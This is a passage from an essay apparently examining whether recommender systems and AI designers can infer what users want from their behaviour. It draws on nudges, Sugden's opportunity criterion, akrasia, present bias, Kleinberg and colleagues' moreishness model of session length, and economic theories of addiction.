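A second example comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized "nudges", small changes in how options are presented that steer people's choices. In their imaginary cafeteria, customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The director has to put something at the front, so Thaler and Sunstein advise her to choose the arrangement that makes customers better off by their own judgment.

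Suppose Joe takes whichever is at the front of the cafeteria counter, cake or fruit. To learn what he really prefers, the cafeteria director needs to know what he would pick if he reasoned perfectly. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and all the relevant facts. He knows how much the fruit would help his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may find that reasoning alone doesn't determine how to weigh one against the other. He still feels drawn to whatever is in front, and taking it would not be an error in reasoning. He could force himself to adopt a fixed ranking, but it might be arbitrary, and the director would learn nothing about Joe from it.

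Infante and colleagues conclude that behavioral economics still relies on the perfectly rational "Econs" of older theory, treating people as faulty Econs with a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The criticism also applies to AI designers who hope to recover what a user would want if she thought clearly, because clear thinking might not produce a single answer.

The criticism has less force in some cases. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who picks the more expensive of two otherwise identical energy tariffs has probably made a mistake. They also allow that a model with two conflicting systems may suit a drug user who keeps trying and failing to quit. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends a form of purification that doesn't assume an inner agent. He bases it on structural rationality, which concerns whether people's attitudes fit together,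 rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how they reason. Something like this seems right for the woman with the videos. Her plan to watch one and her regret about watching twelve were both real attitudes, and a designer can take them seriously without imagining a perfectly rational version of her.

### Opportunity without coherent preferences

If people's preferences aren't coherent, it is hard to praise markets for satisfying them. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden asks whether economists must then give up their presumption in favor of markets, and says his project began with a hunch that they needn't. In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), he instead treats people's opportunity to choose and their responsibility for their choices as morally valuable. On this view, having more options is in a person's interest whether or not she chooses among them consistently.

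Suppose mugs sell for $5. A woman who owns one may refuse to sell it because she wants about $7, then refuse to buy one the next day because she would pay only about $3. An economist who wants to satisfy her preferences has to decide which refusal was the error. Sugden instead cares that she could have had either the mug or the $5 on both days.

In Sugden's 2004 model, rational traders compete to make money from consumers who aren't rational. If a good sells at two prices, a trader can buy it at the lower price and resell it at the higher, and this competition tends to remove the difference. Sugden shows that the economy satisfies his criterion once it reaches equilibrium. *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (Sugden, 2016) extends the result to a stronger criterion. This criterion resembles what economists call the core, the set of outcomes that no group of people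 could improve on by trading only among themselves, but it is defined by opportunities and doesn't require coherent preferences.

The criterion is less helpful when a change removes some options and adds others, since neither the old set of options nor the new one then contains the other. *Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's approach a step in the right direction but objects that it doesn't take psychology seriously enough.

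Sugden's standard also supports a behavioral target less than one might expect. By that standard, a video app should let the woman watch twelve videos if she likes. An optional daily limit or a feed in date order would give her more to choose from. But if the app predicts that she will want a thirteenth video and starts it automatically, it gives her no new opportunity, because she could already press play herself.

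### Wants that producers create

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith (1958) attacked the assumption that consumers arrive with their wants already formed. In *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of *The Affluent Society*, he argued that as societies grow richer, production increasingly creates the wants it satisfies, passively when people envy their neighbors' purchases and actively through advertising. He accepted that a want can have a frivolous or even immoral origin and still deserve satisfaction. But he objected that "one cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants." He compared economists who defended production this way to someone who collects money for more hospital beds while ignoring that the town doctor is knocking over pedestrians to keep the beds full.

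Friedrich Hayek replied to Galbraith in *The ‘Non Sequitur’ of the ‘Dependence Effect’* (1961). He argued that, apart from food, shelter and sex, people learn almost all their wants from the society around them. Nobody wanted novels before anyone had written one, but that does not make literature worthless. He also denied that a producer can determine what consumers want. Each producer tries, but it competes with all the others, and people learn from one another as well as from advertisements. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if producers could decide what consumers will want.

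Hayek was right that a want can matter even if someone else inspired it, but his example doesn't fully answer the charge of circularity. Most people who defend literature would say that novels enrich people's lives, not just that readers keep buying them, and that is a judgment about value as well as demand. Similarly, if a recommender gives people a taste for prank videos, the fact that they then watch more of them doesn't show that they are better off.

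Hayek's point about competition was stronger for the advertising of 1961 than it is for a personalized feed. A billboard showed everyone the same message among many others, while a feed can choose one person's videos for an hour, observe each reaction and adjust. This brings the feed closer to determining what she wants, though it doesn't go that far, and Hayek said Galbraith would have a point if a producer could do so.

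### Unequal votes and other people

If every penny is a vote, the rich have more votes. Hutt thought each person's preferences ought to have equal influence, and he hoped markets would come close. He argued that producers might serve the poor even better than the rich, because there are many poor buyers and the things they buy often get cheaper to make as output grows. That is plausible for phones and free video apps, but much less so for housing in a crowded city. Hutt's commitment to equality also had limits. He criticized apartheid in South Africa, but Desmarais-Tremblay reports that he later proposed weighting citizens' actual votes by income or taxes paid, to counter the effects of enfranchising black South Africans.

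Defenders of markets have a better answer, which is that governments can redistribute money and still let people decide how to spend it. Redistributing money wouldn't fix the inequality in engagement metrics, which weight people by the time they spend. Someone who watches for six hours a day influences total watch time six times as much as someone who watches for one. If the heavy viewer is also the one who most wants to cut down, the metric gives the most weight to the least reliable evidence of what people want.

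Choices can also hurt others. Mill's defense of liberty covered conduct that mainly concerns the person herself, so his followers can accept laws against harming others and leave the rest to individual choice. This works best when the victims can complain or vote. The animals in Barnett's example can do neither, and the laws that might protect them depend largely on the preferences of people who eat meat. An AI company faces the problem more immediately when a user sincerely wants help harassing a former partner, because it needs a reason to refuse other than the user's own preferences.

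### Someone else's menu

People can only choose from what is on offer, and somebody else usually decides what that is. Thaler and Sunstein think this makes opposition to paternalism incoherent, since a cafeteria director, for example, can't display food without influencing what people take. Infante and colleagues reply that economists needn't write their advice for a benevolent planner. They can treat citizens as the principals and public decision-makers as their agents. Citizens who know that the way options are arranged affects their choices may still want those agents to respect what they choose.

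Another problem is that the company offering the choices may want something else from the customer. *Consumer Sovereignty* gives the example of television. The sponsors who pay for programs care about whether viewers buy their products, so viewers who think they are voting for programs by watching them have less influence than they suppose.

The usual reply is that dissatisfied customers can leave, so companies that offer bad options lose business to competitors. This is often true of restaurants, but less true of a social network when all of someone's friends are on it. Some users would also prefer that the product did not exist for anyone, and no app can offer them that option.

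### Which behaviors the case covers

Even for ordinary goods, according to *Consumer Sovereignty*, leaving buyers to look after themselves works well only if they can get adequate information without much effort or expense, sellers face strong competition, and an occasional mistake does little damage. A choice between two music services comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, because a customer can try each for a month, ask her friends, and cancel the one she likes less.

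Mill's argument is much weaker for a click in the middle of a session, because the viewer knows her own circumstances but not the next video. A click also takes almost as little effort as talking, so the argument for trusting actions over words provides little reason to rely on it. A designer could decline to treat the click as a request for ten more videos without disrespecting her, as long as she could still find them herself.

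Return visits fall in between, since some are deliberate and others are habitual. Joe Edelman has outlined an interview that could help distinguish meaningful choices from mere revealed preferences, but he doesn't suggest that anyone could run it at the scale of a recommender system.

Companies could instead give more weight to choices people make about the service itself, such as paying for it, leaving it, turning off autoplay or setting a time limit. Even these choices can conflict. If in the morning the woman sets a limit of one video for the evening, then dismisses the limit after dinner, both choices are deliberate, and a rule of respecting her choices doesn't determine which one the app should follow.

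## Weakness of will, and why longer use can mean less benefit

A woman might set a one-video limit in the morning and dismiss it after dinner while still believing that she ought to stop. Philosophers have argued since Plato about whether this kind of akrasia, or weakness of will, is possible. The answer affects how much an observer can learn about her from her behavior.

### Acting against one's own judgment

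In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates says that no one who knows or believes that a better course is open to him will carry on with a worse one. He thinks that people who seem to give in to pleasure have misjudged it, because nearby pleasures, like nearby objects, look bigger than they are. If he is right, then when the woman played the twelfth video, she thought that was the best thing to do. She may have been wrong, but an observer can infer her judgment from what she did.

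The British philosopher R. M. Hare defended a similar view in 1952. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, he held that someone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is giving herself a command, and that accepting a command means carrying it out if she can. On this view, a person who fails to do what she says she ought to do either can't help it or is only repeating what other people would say. J. L. Austin's example of a diner at a college high table suggests a third possibility. The dessert is an ice cream cut into one portion per person, and the diner takes two. He may think he shouldn't, but he doesn't snatch or lose control, and people often give in to temptation just as calmly.

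Aristotle accepted in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people act against their own decisions. He thought the akratic, or weak-willed, person knows better only as a drunk man knows the verses he is reciting. He distinguished this person from the self-indulgent one, who has decided to live for pleasure and doesn't regret it. An app would log the same twelve videos for either of them. On Aristotle's account, regret helps show which of them the user is.

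The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the standard modern definition in 1970. A person acts akratically if she intentionally does one thing while believing that she could do another and judging that the other would be better, all things considered. Two plausible principles seem to make this impossible: people who act intentionally, and believe they are free to choose, do what they most want to do, and they most want to do what they judge better. Davidson kept both principles and argued that akrasia involves two different judgments. Someone watching videos may conclude from the reasons she has weighed that, all things considered, she should stop, yet act on the unconditional judgment that watching another is better. Holding both judgments is irrational but possible. Her act then reveals what she most wanted at that moment, but not what she thought her reasons favored.

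Richard Holton separates weakness of will from akrasia. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, he thinks a resolution is an intention that someone forms to overcome inclinations she expects to have later. She is weak-willed if she unreasonably revises the resolution because of those inclinations. Holton also thinks that temptation often changes people's judgment. By the twelfth video, the woman may sincerely believe that one more is fine. In that case she isn't akratic, but she is still weak-willed.

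To apply Holton's account, an observer needs to know what she resolved earlier and whether she had a good reason to change her mind. If she learned at dinner that her morning meeting was canceled, watching more videos might be sensible. *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* (2019) disputes Holton's account, drawing on Aristotle to argue that akrasia is the more basic failure and that a broken resolution is a failed attempt to deal with it. Holton and May tested how people use the term in *What in the world is weakness of will?* and concluded that the ordinary concept is a loose cluster that neither definition fully captures.

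Resolutions may also be fragile. Holton thinks they work by pairing an intention with a second intention not to let temptation undermine the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) develops the objection that temptation can wear down the second intention as easily as the first. A time limit with a "dismiss" button has the same problem, because the person who wants another video also decides whether the limit still applies.

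### Plans that reverse

Economists usually leave aside what people judge to be best and model how they weigh the present against the future. In a common formula for present bias, which the economist David Laibson developed in the 1990s, a person values a course of action at

U = u₀ + βΣδᵗuₜ

Here u₀ is the benefit she gets now, uₜ is the benefit she gets t days from now, and the sum runs over all future days. Drawbacks count as negative benefits. The factor δ is an ordinary discount that compounds with each day of delay. The factor β, between 0 and 1, shrinks all future benefits by the same proportion. A person with a β of 1 has no present bias.

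Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 1, so the woman gives every future day half the weight of today, however far off it is. A late video gives her 6 units of enjoyment in the evening, but tiredness the next day takes away 8 units. The day before, both the enjoyment and the tiredness lie in the future, so she values watching at 0.5 × (6 − 8) = −1 and plans not to watch. When the evening comes, the enjoyment counts in full and the tiredness still counts at half. She now values watching at 6 − 0.5 × 8 = 2, so she watches, even though she has learned nothing new about the video or how tired she will be.

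Ordinary impatience would not produce this reversal. If β were 1 and δ were 0.7, she would value the video at 6 − 0.7 × 8 = 0.4 in the evening and at 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 the day before. Both values are positive, so she would plan to watch it and then watch it.

### Films for tonight and films for next week

Films are a good test of the theory because some are fun immediately and others are more rewarding later. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) asked people to make real choices between highbrow and lowbrow films. Bushong (2022) reports the figures in *Applications of Present Bias*, a set of university lecture slides. Participants chose from 24 films, including the highbrow *Schindler's List* and the lowbrow *Four Weddings and a Funeral*. A lowbrow film was the choice of 66% of participants for that same night, 37% for a week later and 29% for two weeks later.

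Present bias predicts this pattern, but other explanations are possible. Bushong asks whether people's uncertainty about their future preferences could explain it. A taste for variety may also contribute, since Read and colleagues found that people chose a wider mix of films when they picked them all at once than when they picked them one at a time.

Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, looked for the same pattern among paying customers. Quickflix, an Australian company, mailed DVDs to subscribers, who could keep three at a time with no due dates or late fees. Customers therefore chose films in advance and decided later when to watch them. The data covered 4,474 customers and 101,545 rentals over four months in 2006. Volunteers had rated 500 of the films on how much people feel they should watch them and how much people want to, and the researchers used those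 ratings to estimate scores for the rest.

Customers kept "should" films longer than "want" films. On average, the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline*, a wartime documentary, about a day and a half longer than the action film *Alien vs. Predator*. The researchers also examined 11,964 pairs of films that customers had rented one after the other. Customers returned the second film before the first 13.3% of the time when the first was more of a "should" than the second, and 11.3% of the time when it was more of a "want."

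A difference of two percentage points is small, and most reversals must have had other causes. The true effect may be larger, because some customers had watched the first film before the second arrived and so had no chance to change their minds. In separate analyses of individual customers, only 55% tended to hold "should" films longer.

Customers might also have had a good reason to keep a documentary on the shelf, since people who are rarely in the mood for one may want it at hand when they are. Milkman and colleagues reply that the gap in holding times shrank as customers gained experience, which one wouldn't expect if the delay had been sensible all along. They also surveyed 121 people who had returned films out of order. About 65% said that the "want" film was more appealing when the time came, but 31% said that they were saving the other one for the right mood. Present bias seems to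 be the main explanation, but the delay may have been reasonable for a sizable minority.

### Paying to restrict oneself

People who expect to be tempted can use a commitment device, an arrangement that removes some of their later options or makes them less attractive. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them. A modern equivalent is an app lock that the user can't undo until morning.

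Demand for such devices is evidence that people want to keep to their plans. Milkman and colleagues describe a study in which a bank in the Philippines offered former clients a savings account that restricted withdrawals. Women whose answers to hypothetical questions showed more present bias were more likely to open one.

Few people will pay much for commitment, though. Bushong describes an experiment by Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2015), in which 102 participants divided a tedious job, transcribing blurry Greek letters, between two dates. They put off more of the work when they decided on the first date than when they decided earlier. The researchers then offered to make the earlier decision much more likely to count. When the offer was free, 59% accepted, but almost nobody did when it cost money. Those who accepted the free offer had shown more present bias. The stakes were low,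 so this doesn't show that people would refuse to pay for help with a serious problem.

Present bias itself lowers what people will pay for a lock that stops them from watching. The day before, the woman in the example expects the video to leave her 2 units worse off. But she counts that future loss at half weight, so she would pay at most 1 unit that day for a lock that prevented it.

Many people also fail to foresee the problem. In a later experiment by Augenblick and Rabin, which Bushong also describes, participants chose about six fewer tasks for the same day than for a future day. Their predictions of their own later choices matched their current plans instead of what they went on to do. Economists call people sophisticated if they foresee their own reversals and naive if they don't, and a fully naive person has no reason to want a lock.

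People who only partly understand their self-control problem may be worse off with a commitment device than without one. Researchers in rural India offered people at risk of high blood pressure contracts to pay in advance for three visits to a doctor. Some contracts included an extra deposit that patients got back if they came. Between 62% and 77% of those who signed up paid but never visited the doctor.

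An app designer can conclude little from low use of an optional time limit. Users who leave it off may be happy with how they spend their evenings, may value the freedom to change their minds, or may wrongly expect to stop on their own.

### Chips and salad

Kleinberg and colleagues ask what happens when a company tries to serve people like this by watching what they do. They compare the company to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has nearly finished. The guest may love chips, or he may hope that someone will take the bowl away, even though he'll keep eating if it is refilled. The host could safely refill the bowl if it had held salad.

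Like the host in this story, the platform in the model means well. It cares only about its users' welfare, not advertising revenue, but it can't observe their welfare, only how long they stay. If the model is right, switching from advertising to subscriptions wouldn't be enough to fix this problem.

Kleinberg and colleagues call the user's impulsive side system 1 and her forward-looking side system 2. As well as choosing whether to open the app, system 2 decides when she has had enough. Four quantities determine what happens:

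- v̄ is the average value of an item to system 2, for as long as system 2 still wants more.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to system 1 so strongly that the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness."

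Each visit has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 wants to stop. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each item in this phase has a net value of v̄ − W.

In the second phase, the user's system 2 wants to leave, but she stays until an item doesn't grip system 1. She leaves at once if the last item of the first phase doesn't grip it. On average, she sees p/(1 − p) extra items. These give system 2 nothing, and each takes up time that would have been worth W to her elsewhere.

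Adding the phases gives the average benefit of a visit and its average length:

benefit = (v̄ − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, system 2 doesn't open the app, so session length and benefit are both zero. Both terms in the length formula make the session longer, but the second term in the benefit formula is a loss.

### The same session, more or less benefit

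Suppose q = 0.9, v̄ = 1.2 and W = 1. With p = 0, the user sees ten items on average and gains 0.2 from each, for a total benefit of 2. If the platform finds content with p = 0.5, she stays for one extra item, so the session grows to 11 and the benefit falls to 1. At p = 2/3 she stays for two extra items, and the benefit falls to 0. If p rises further, she stops opening the app.

The platform could instead have found better content, which users value more and want more of. Raising q and v̄ together by about 0.009 also lengthens the average session to 11 items, and raising them by about 0.017 lengthens it to 12.

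| Average session | Benefit if moreishness rises | Benefit if quality rises |
|---|---|---|
| 10 items | 2 | 2 |
| 11 items | 1 | 2.3 |
| 12 items | 0 | 2.6 |

An A/B test would show the same gain in average session length in both cases. If the platform launches whatever wins such tests, and the available changes mostly affect moreishness, it will grow steadily until users quit "cold turkey." Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with no benefit.

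Looking at data on every session instead of just the average wouldn't fully solve the platform's problem. In the model, p and q affect session length in the same way, so swapping their values leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. For content with v̄ = 6, if q is 0.9 and p is 0.5, the average session is 11 items and the benefit is 49. Swapping the two values leaves the session lengths the same but reduces the benefit to 1.

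Moreish content isn't always bad, since system 2 may also value what appeals to system 1. Suppose v̄ rises with moreishness, as v̄ = 1.2 + 0.4p, and the other numbers stay the same. The benefit then rises from 2 at p = 0 to 3 at p = 0.5, because better items more than make up for the one extra item in the session. It then falls to zero at about p = 0.84, where sessions reach their maximum of about 15 items. Longer sessions therefore indicate more benefit only up to p = 0.5, after which they indicate less.

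Sessions can also grow at the user's expense without system 1's influence. If a platform replaces one clear instructional video with a long series, people may stay because it takes longer to get what they came for. With p = 0, q = 0.95 and v̄ = 1.05, the average session lasts 20 items and the benefit is only 1. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximizing session length can leave users worse off than they could have been only if the content that produces the longest sessions is more moreish than the content that is best for them, or if people want it for longer but value each item less.

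### Finding out which kind of content it is

A platform can learn more by asking users how much time they wanted to spend and comparing their answers with how long they stayed. In the model, the unwanted part is p/(1 − p) items, so this comparison gives an estimate of p. Eliminating unwanted time shouldn't be the goal in itself, because someone who never opens the app has no unwanted time but also gets no benefit from it. In the example where quality rises with moreishness, the user is best off with one unwanted item per visit.

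The platform can also count visits. If sessions get longer while fewer people come, its content has probably become more moreish and less valuable.

Designers can also learn from interrupting people. A suggested break gives system 2 a chance to end the session. It will make little difference to someone who still wants more, but will end many sessions that system 1 was prolonging. Autoplay removes that chance. If turning it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. These inferences depend on the designer's beliefs about how a break or autoplay affects users, and those beliefs can't come from the data.

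Even the number of options on the screen matters. If each thumbnail has a 10% chance of attracting system 1, a page of six will attract it 47% of the time. More options also help system 2 find something good, so there is a best number for the user. Kleinberg and colleagues find that the number that maximizes session length tends to be higher than this, though in some cases it is lower.

How much this matters in practice depends on how much of the data comes from impulsive behavior. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that signals such as clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, especially where users produce a lot of them.

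### Which self counts

The model's conclusions depend on treating system 2's preferences as the person's actual preferences, a choice Kleinberg and colleagues openly acknowledge. Any pleasure system 1 gets from the extra items is therefore not counted. If each extra item gave the user idle fun worth 0.5, her benefit at p = 2/3 would be 1 instead of 0. If that fun were worth 1, the same as anything else she could be doing, the longer sessions would do her no harm.

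The planning self isn't always right. In *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons*, Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2008) define a "want" option as one that gives more pleasure now and less benefit later than a "should" option. They stress that the "should" option may still be worse overall, if the immediate pleasure of the "want" option is large enough. Someone who weighed all future days equally would count that pleasure when planning. But people who pick a film for next week may be thinking about the kind of person they would like to be, and forget how tired they'll be on a Thursday night. Read and colleagues ended their study by asking which choices come closer to what people "really" want.

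Philosophers have also questioned whether acting against one's better judgment is always a failing. Yao's *Strong-willed Akrasia* explores the possibility that doing so can take strength of will. In a familiar example, Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn believes that he ought to turn in Jim, a man escaping slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. Huck's sympathy is a better guide than his considered judgment. Similarly, a woman who resolves to answer email until midnight might do better to watch videos with her sister. Critics who doubt that people have an inner rational agent would add that, even on reflection, a person may have no settled view about how many videos are enough.

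System 2 in the model can value fun, since v̄ can include any enjoyment that the user is glad to have had. In the worked example, system 2's preferred number of videos averages ten. Treating system 2 as the user's real self seems reasonable when her plan, later regret and self-imposed limits all agree, but it is much harder to defend when the only evidence is that she once said she would watch less.

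### What the model leaves out

The model also assumes that users know what a visit will be worth to them on average, which protects them because they leave once the benefit falls below zero. But the Greek-letter experiments suggest that many people expect to follow their plans. Suppose that, in the original example, p is really 0.75 but the user believes it is 0.5. She opens the app expecting a benefit of 1, but stays for 13 items and ends up 1 unit worse off. If she never corrects her estimate, she will keep coming back and will look like a loyal user. Experience might teach her, as it seems to have taught the Quickflix customers, though they had weeks to notice that they hadn't watched a film.

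Other simplifications are less troubling. In the model, system 2 loses interest all at once, but Kleinberg and colleagues show that users behave much the same if interest fades gradually. The model also draws every item from the same unchanging pool, while a real feed adapts to each user.

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user who tries to steer an algorithm that learns from her behavior. In one example, she opens a music app to play calm music while she works. She chooses the first track, and autoplay chooses the rest until she stops it and picks another. If she impulsively listens longer to livelier music, the algorithm may favor it. To steer the algorithm away from that music, she has to keep how often she plays it below a certain threshold. She therefore has to manage both her own impulses and what the algorithm learns about her.

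In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users also stay the same from one visit to the next. A moreish video can keep someone up tonight, but it doesn't make her want videos more tomorrow or feel worse without them. In models of addiction, past use of an addictive substance changes how much a person benefits from using it again and how she feels when she stops.

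## Addiction as rational choice and as compulsion

Economists long modeled addiction as a habit in which past use makes people want more today. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1988) added that addicts can foresee this effect. They argued that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that addicts look ahead and follow a consistent plan based on stable preferences. They count someone as potentially addicted to a good if using more of it now leads her to use more later. By that definition, people can be addicted to work, music, television and religion as well as to cigarettes and heroin.

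### The stock of past use

In the model, what a person gets from a good depends on c, how much she uses now, and on S, a stock of past use. The stock changes at the rate

dS/dt = c − δS

Each use adds to the stock, and a fraction δ of the stock fades each day. If δ is 0.1, a woman who smokes 20 cigarettes a day ends up with a stock of 200. If she quits, the stock halves in about a week.

A larger stock of a harmful good makes the same amount of use less satisfying, which is a form of tolerance. It also makes each additional cigarette more valuable to her. Reinforcement, the tendency of present use to increase later use, depends on whether this second effect is strong enough. A rational smoker counts the future harm of a cigarette as part of its price, and that harm may grow as the stock does. Becker and Murphy show that use today increases use tomorrow only if

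(σ + 2δ)k > m

Here σ is the rate at which she discounts the future, k is how much each unit of stock raises the value of further use, and m is how quickly additional stock becomes more harmful. Economists call this condition adjacent complementarity. Impatient people meet it more easily, so the model implies that they are more prone to harmful addictions.

### Why an announced price rise cuts use today

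A simplified version with two days shows how the future affects present use. Suppose that a smoker starts with no stock, and her first cigarettes today are worth about 12 units each, but each one she smokes lowers the value of the next by 1. Cigarettes cost 1 today. Each one also does 9 units of harm tomorrow and makes every cigarette she smokes tomorrow worth 0.5 more. If she smokes c₁ today and c₂ tomorrow, when the price is p₂, her best plan satisfies

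12 − c₁ + 0.5c₂ = 1 + 9

12 + 0.5c₁ − c₂ = p₂

The left side of each equation is the benefit of one more cigarette, and the right side is its cost. If tomorrow's price is also 1, she smokes 10 today and 16 tomorrow. If the government announces that tomorrow's price will be 4, she smokes 8 today and 12 tomorrow. Today's price hasn't changed, but she expects to smoke less tomorrow, so building up a stock now has less benefit and does as much harm as before. A myopic smoker, who ignores tomorrow, would smoke 11 today in either case.

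### Tipping points and unhappy addicts

When complementarity is strong, the model has a tipping point. Use falls to zero if the stock is below that point and climbs, often to a high and stable level, if the stock is above it. A stressful period can therefore push someone past the tipping point and leave them addicted after the stress ends. Becker and Murphy suggest that this happened to some American soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam, though most stopped after coming home. The tipping point also explains why people end strong addictions by going "cold turkey". Once a smoker plans to smoke little in the future, smoking a lot today is no longer worthwhile.

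Critics objected that the rational addiction model implies addicts are happy, when many are miserable. Becker and Murphy replied that people often become addicted because of a divorce or a death, and would be unhappier still without the drug. They compared smokers who say they want to quit but can't to single people who say they want to marry but can't. In their view, both will act once they find a way to make the long-term benefits exceed the short-term costs.

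That reply works for a smoker who is trying one method after another, but less well for people in one study of quitting, who tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit. A consistent planner might use nicotine gum because it makes it easier not to smoke. But she has no reason to make smoking more unpleasant, because she can simply choose not to smoke.

### The cigarette tests

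Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, tested the theory of rational addiction on cigarette sales in American states from 1955 to 1985. Sales were lower when the next year's price was higher, as the theory predicts. Elasticity, the percentage change in use for each 1% rise in price, was almost twice as large in the long run as in the short run. This also fits the theory, since the stock of past consumption takes time to adjust.

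Studies of individual smokers gave more mixed results. *Men, Women, and Addiction* (Chaloupka, 1990) estimated a long-run price elasticity of about −0.60 for men but found that women hardly responded to prices. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (1990) found that younger and less educated people behaved more myopically.

The sales tests have a basic weakness, because smokers can't respond to a price rise they don't know about. Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, found that states had enacted only 8 of 160 cigarette tax changes as much as a year in advance. The earlier result reversed when they allowed each state its own trend. Sales can also rise before a tax increase because people stock up. In California, sales rose from 6.68 packs per person in November 1988 to 8.71 in December, just before the tax went up by 25 cents.

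Gruber and Köszegi instead looked at the months between a tax increase becoming law and taking effect. They used American birth records from 1989 to 1996, which include how much each mother smoked. Mothers already smoked less in those months, with an elasticity of about −0.18. This is good evidence against complete myopia, at least among pregnant women. Pregnancy might make people think about the future more than usual, so other smokers may respond differently.

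### Looking ahead without following the plan

People can foresee the future and still give it too little weight when they choose. Gruber and Köszegi added present bias to Becker and Murphy's model, which includes a stock of past use, and found that smokers in the combined model also cut back when they expect a price rise.

The two-day example gives the same result. If the smoker counts everything that happens tomorrow at half weight, she smokes about 10.6 cigarettes today when tomorrow's price is 1 and about 9.7 when it is 4. An observer who saw her smoke less when a higher price was announced might take her for a rational addict. But at the lower price, she would have planned yesterday to smoke only 10 today.

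In principle, how strongly smokers respond to price rises at different dates could show how present-biased they are. Gruber and Köszegi's data were too imprecise for this, so their case for present bias rests on other evidence. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% had quit by then. Of those who smoked more than a pack a day, 74% of those who expected to quit were still smoking, compared with 72% of those who didn't expect to. Adult smokers tried to quit about once every eight and a half months, and 54% of serious attempts failed within a week. Rational addicts might also fail while learning what works, but it is hard to see why they would learn so slowly.

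If smokers are rational, a cigarette tax should cover only the harm they do to others, but if they are present-biased, it should also cover some of the harm they do to themselves. In the example, the present-biased smoker would smoke exactly the 10 cigarettes she had planned if today's cigarettes were taxed at 0.5 and the money was returned to her as a lump sum. Gruber and Köszegi valued the life that smokers lose at $30.45 per pack. Assuming a mild bias, in which smokers count everything after the current month at 90% of its value, they estimated that the best tax was at least $1 a pack higher than under rational addiction. They used smokers' long-run preferences as the standard, and data on smoking can't settle whether that is the right choice.

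### Do cigarette taxes make smokers happier?

If smoking behavior fits both theories, data on happiness might distinguish them. A tax makes a rational addict worse off, because she could already have cut down by the same amount if she had wanted to. But it can help a present-biased smoker who knows she has a problem, by getting her to cut down when her willpower isn't enough.

Gruber and Mullainathan (2002), in *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?*, compared surveys of happiness with changes in cigarette taxes across American states and Canadian provinces. They used age, education and other characteristics to predict who was likely to smoke, because taxes affect who actually does, and compared likely smokers with everyone else in the same state or province. Each extra cent of tax reduced the share of likely smokers who were unhappy by 0.156 percentage points in the United States and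 0.048 in Canada. Other taxes had no similar effect.

These effects are suspiciously large, since extrapolating them implies that cutting smoking by 60% would eliminate all unhappiness among American smokers. Later studies also conflict with them. In *Smoking Bans, Cigarette Prices and Life Satisfaction*, Odermatt and Stutzer (2015) studied 629,930 people in 40 European countries and regions from 1990 to 2011 and found that higher cigarette prices made likely smokers less satisfied with their lives. In preliminary results, *Do Cigarette Taxes and Smoke-Free Air Laws Affect Subjective Well-Being?* reported the same for American smokers from 2005 to 2010.

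A fall in smokers' happiness after a tax increase wouldn't prove that they are rational, because present-biased smokers who don't recognize their problem would see the tax only as a higher price, as Gruber and Mullainathan note. Odermatt and Stutzer found that smoking bans raised the life satisfaction of smokers who had recently tried to quit and failed, while higher prices lowered it. Neither rational addiction nor simple present bias easily explains why these smokers would benefit from bans but not from higher prices.

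### Cues that trigger mistakes

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel model addiction in *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes* (2004). In their model, a person is normally in a "cold" mode, in which she weighs costs and benefits. A cue, such as the smell of smoke or a bar where she used to drink, can switch her into a "hot" mode, in which she uses the drug regardless of her preferences. Past use makes cues more powerful. In the cold mode, she knows this and can decide whether to go to a party, stay at home or enter rehabilitation.

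Some use is therefore a mistake, even by the user's own standards at the time. Higher prices don't prevent this mistaken use, because someone in the hot mode ignores them, so a tax mostly leaves her with less money. A ban can help by removing the cue, which fits the European findings.

In this model, the choices people make away from cues, such as taking a detour to avoid the doughnut shop, reveal more about their preferences than the choices they make in the hot mode. But a record of purchases doesn't show which mode someone was in.

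### Wanting without liking

Brain research gives some support to the idea that people can pursue what they don't value. In 1993, the neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge proposed that addictive drugs sensitize the brain systems that make rewards and their cues attractive. They call this pull "wanting", in quotation marks, to distinguish it from a considered desire. They call the pleasure of a reward "liking", and argue that different brain mechanisms produce it. With repeated drug use, "wanting" can grow while "liking" stays the same or declines. The sensitization can last for years, so a cue may cause a relapse long after withdrawal ends.

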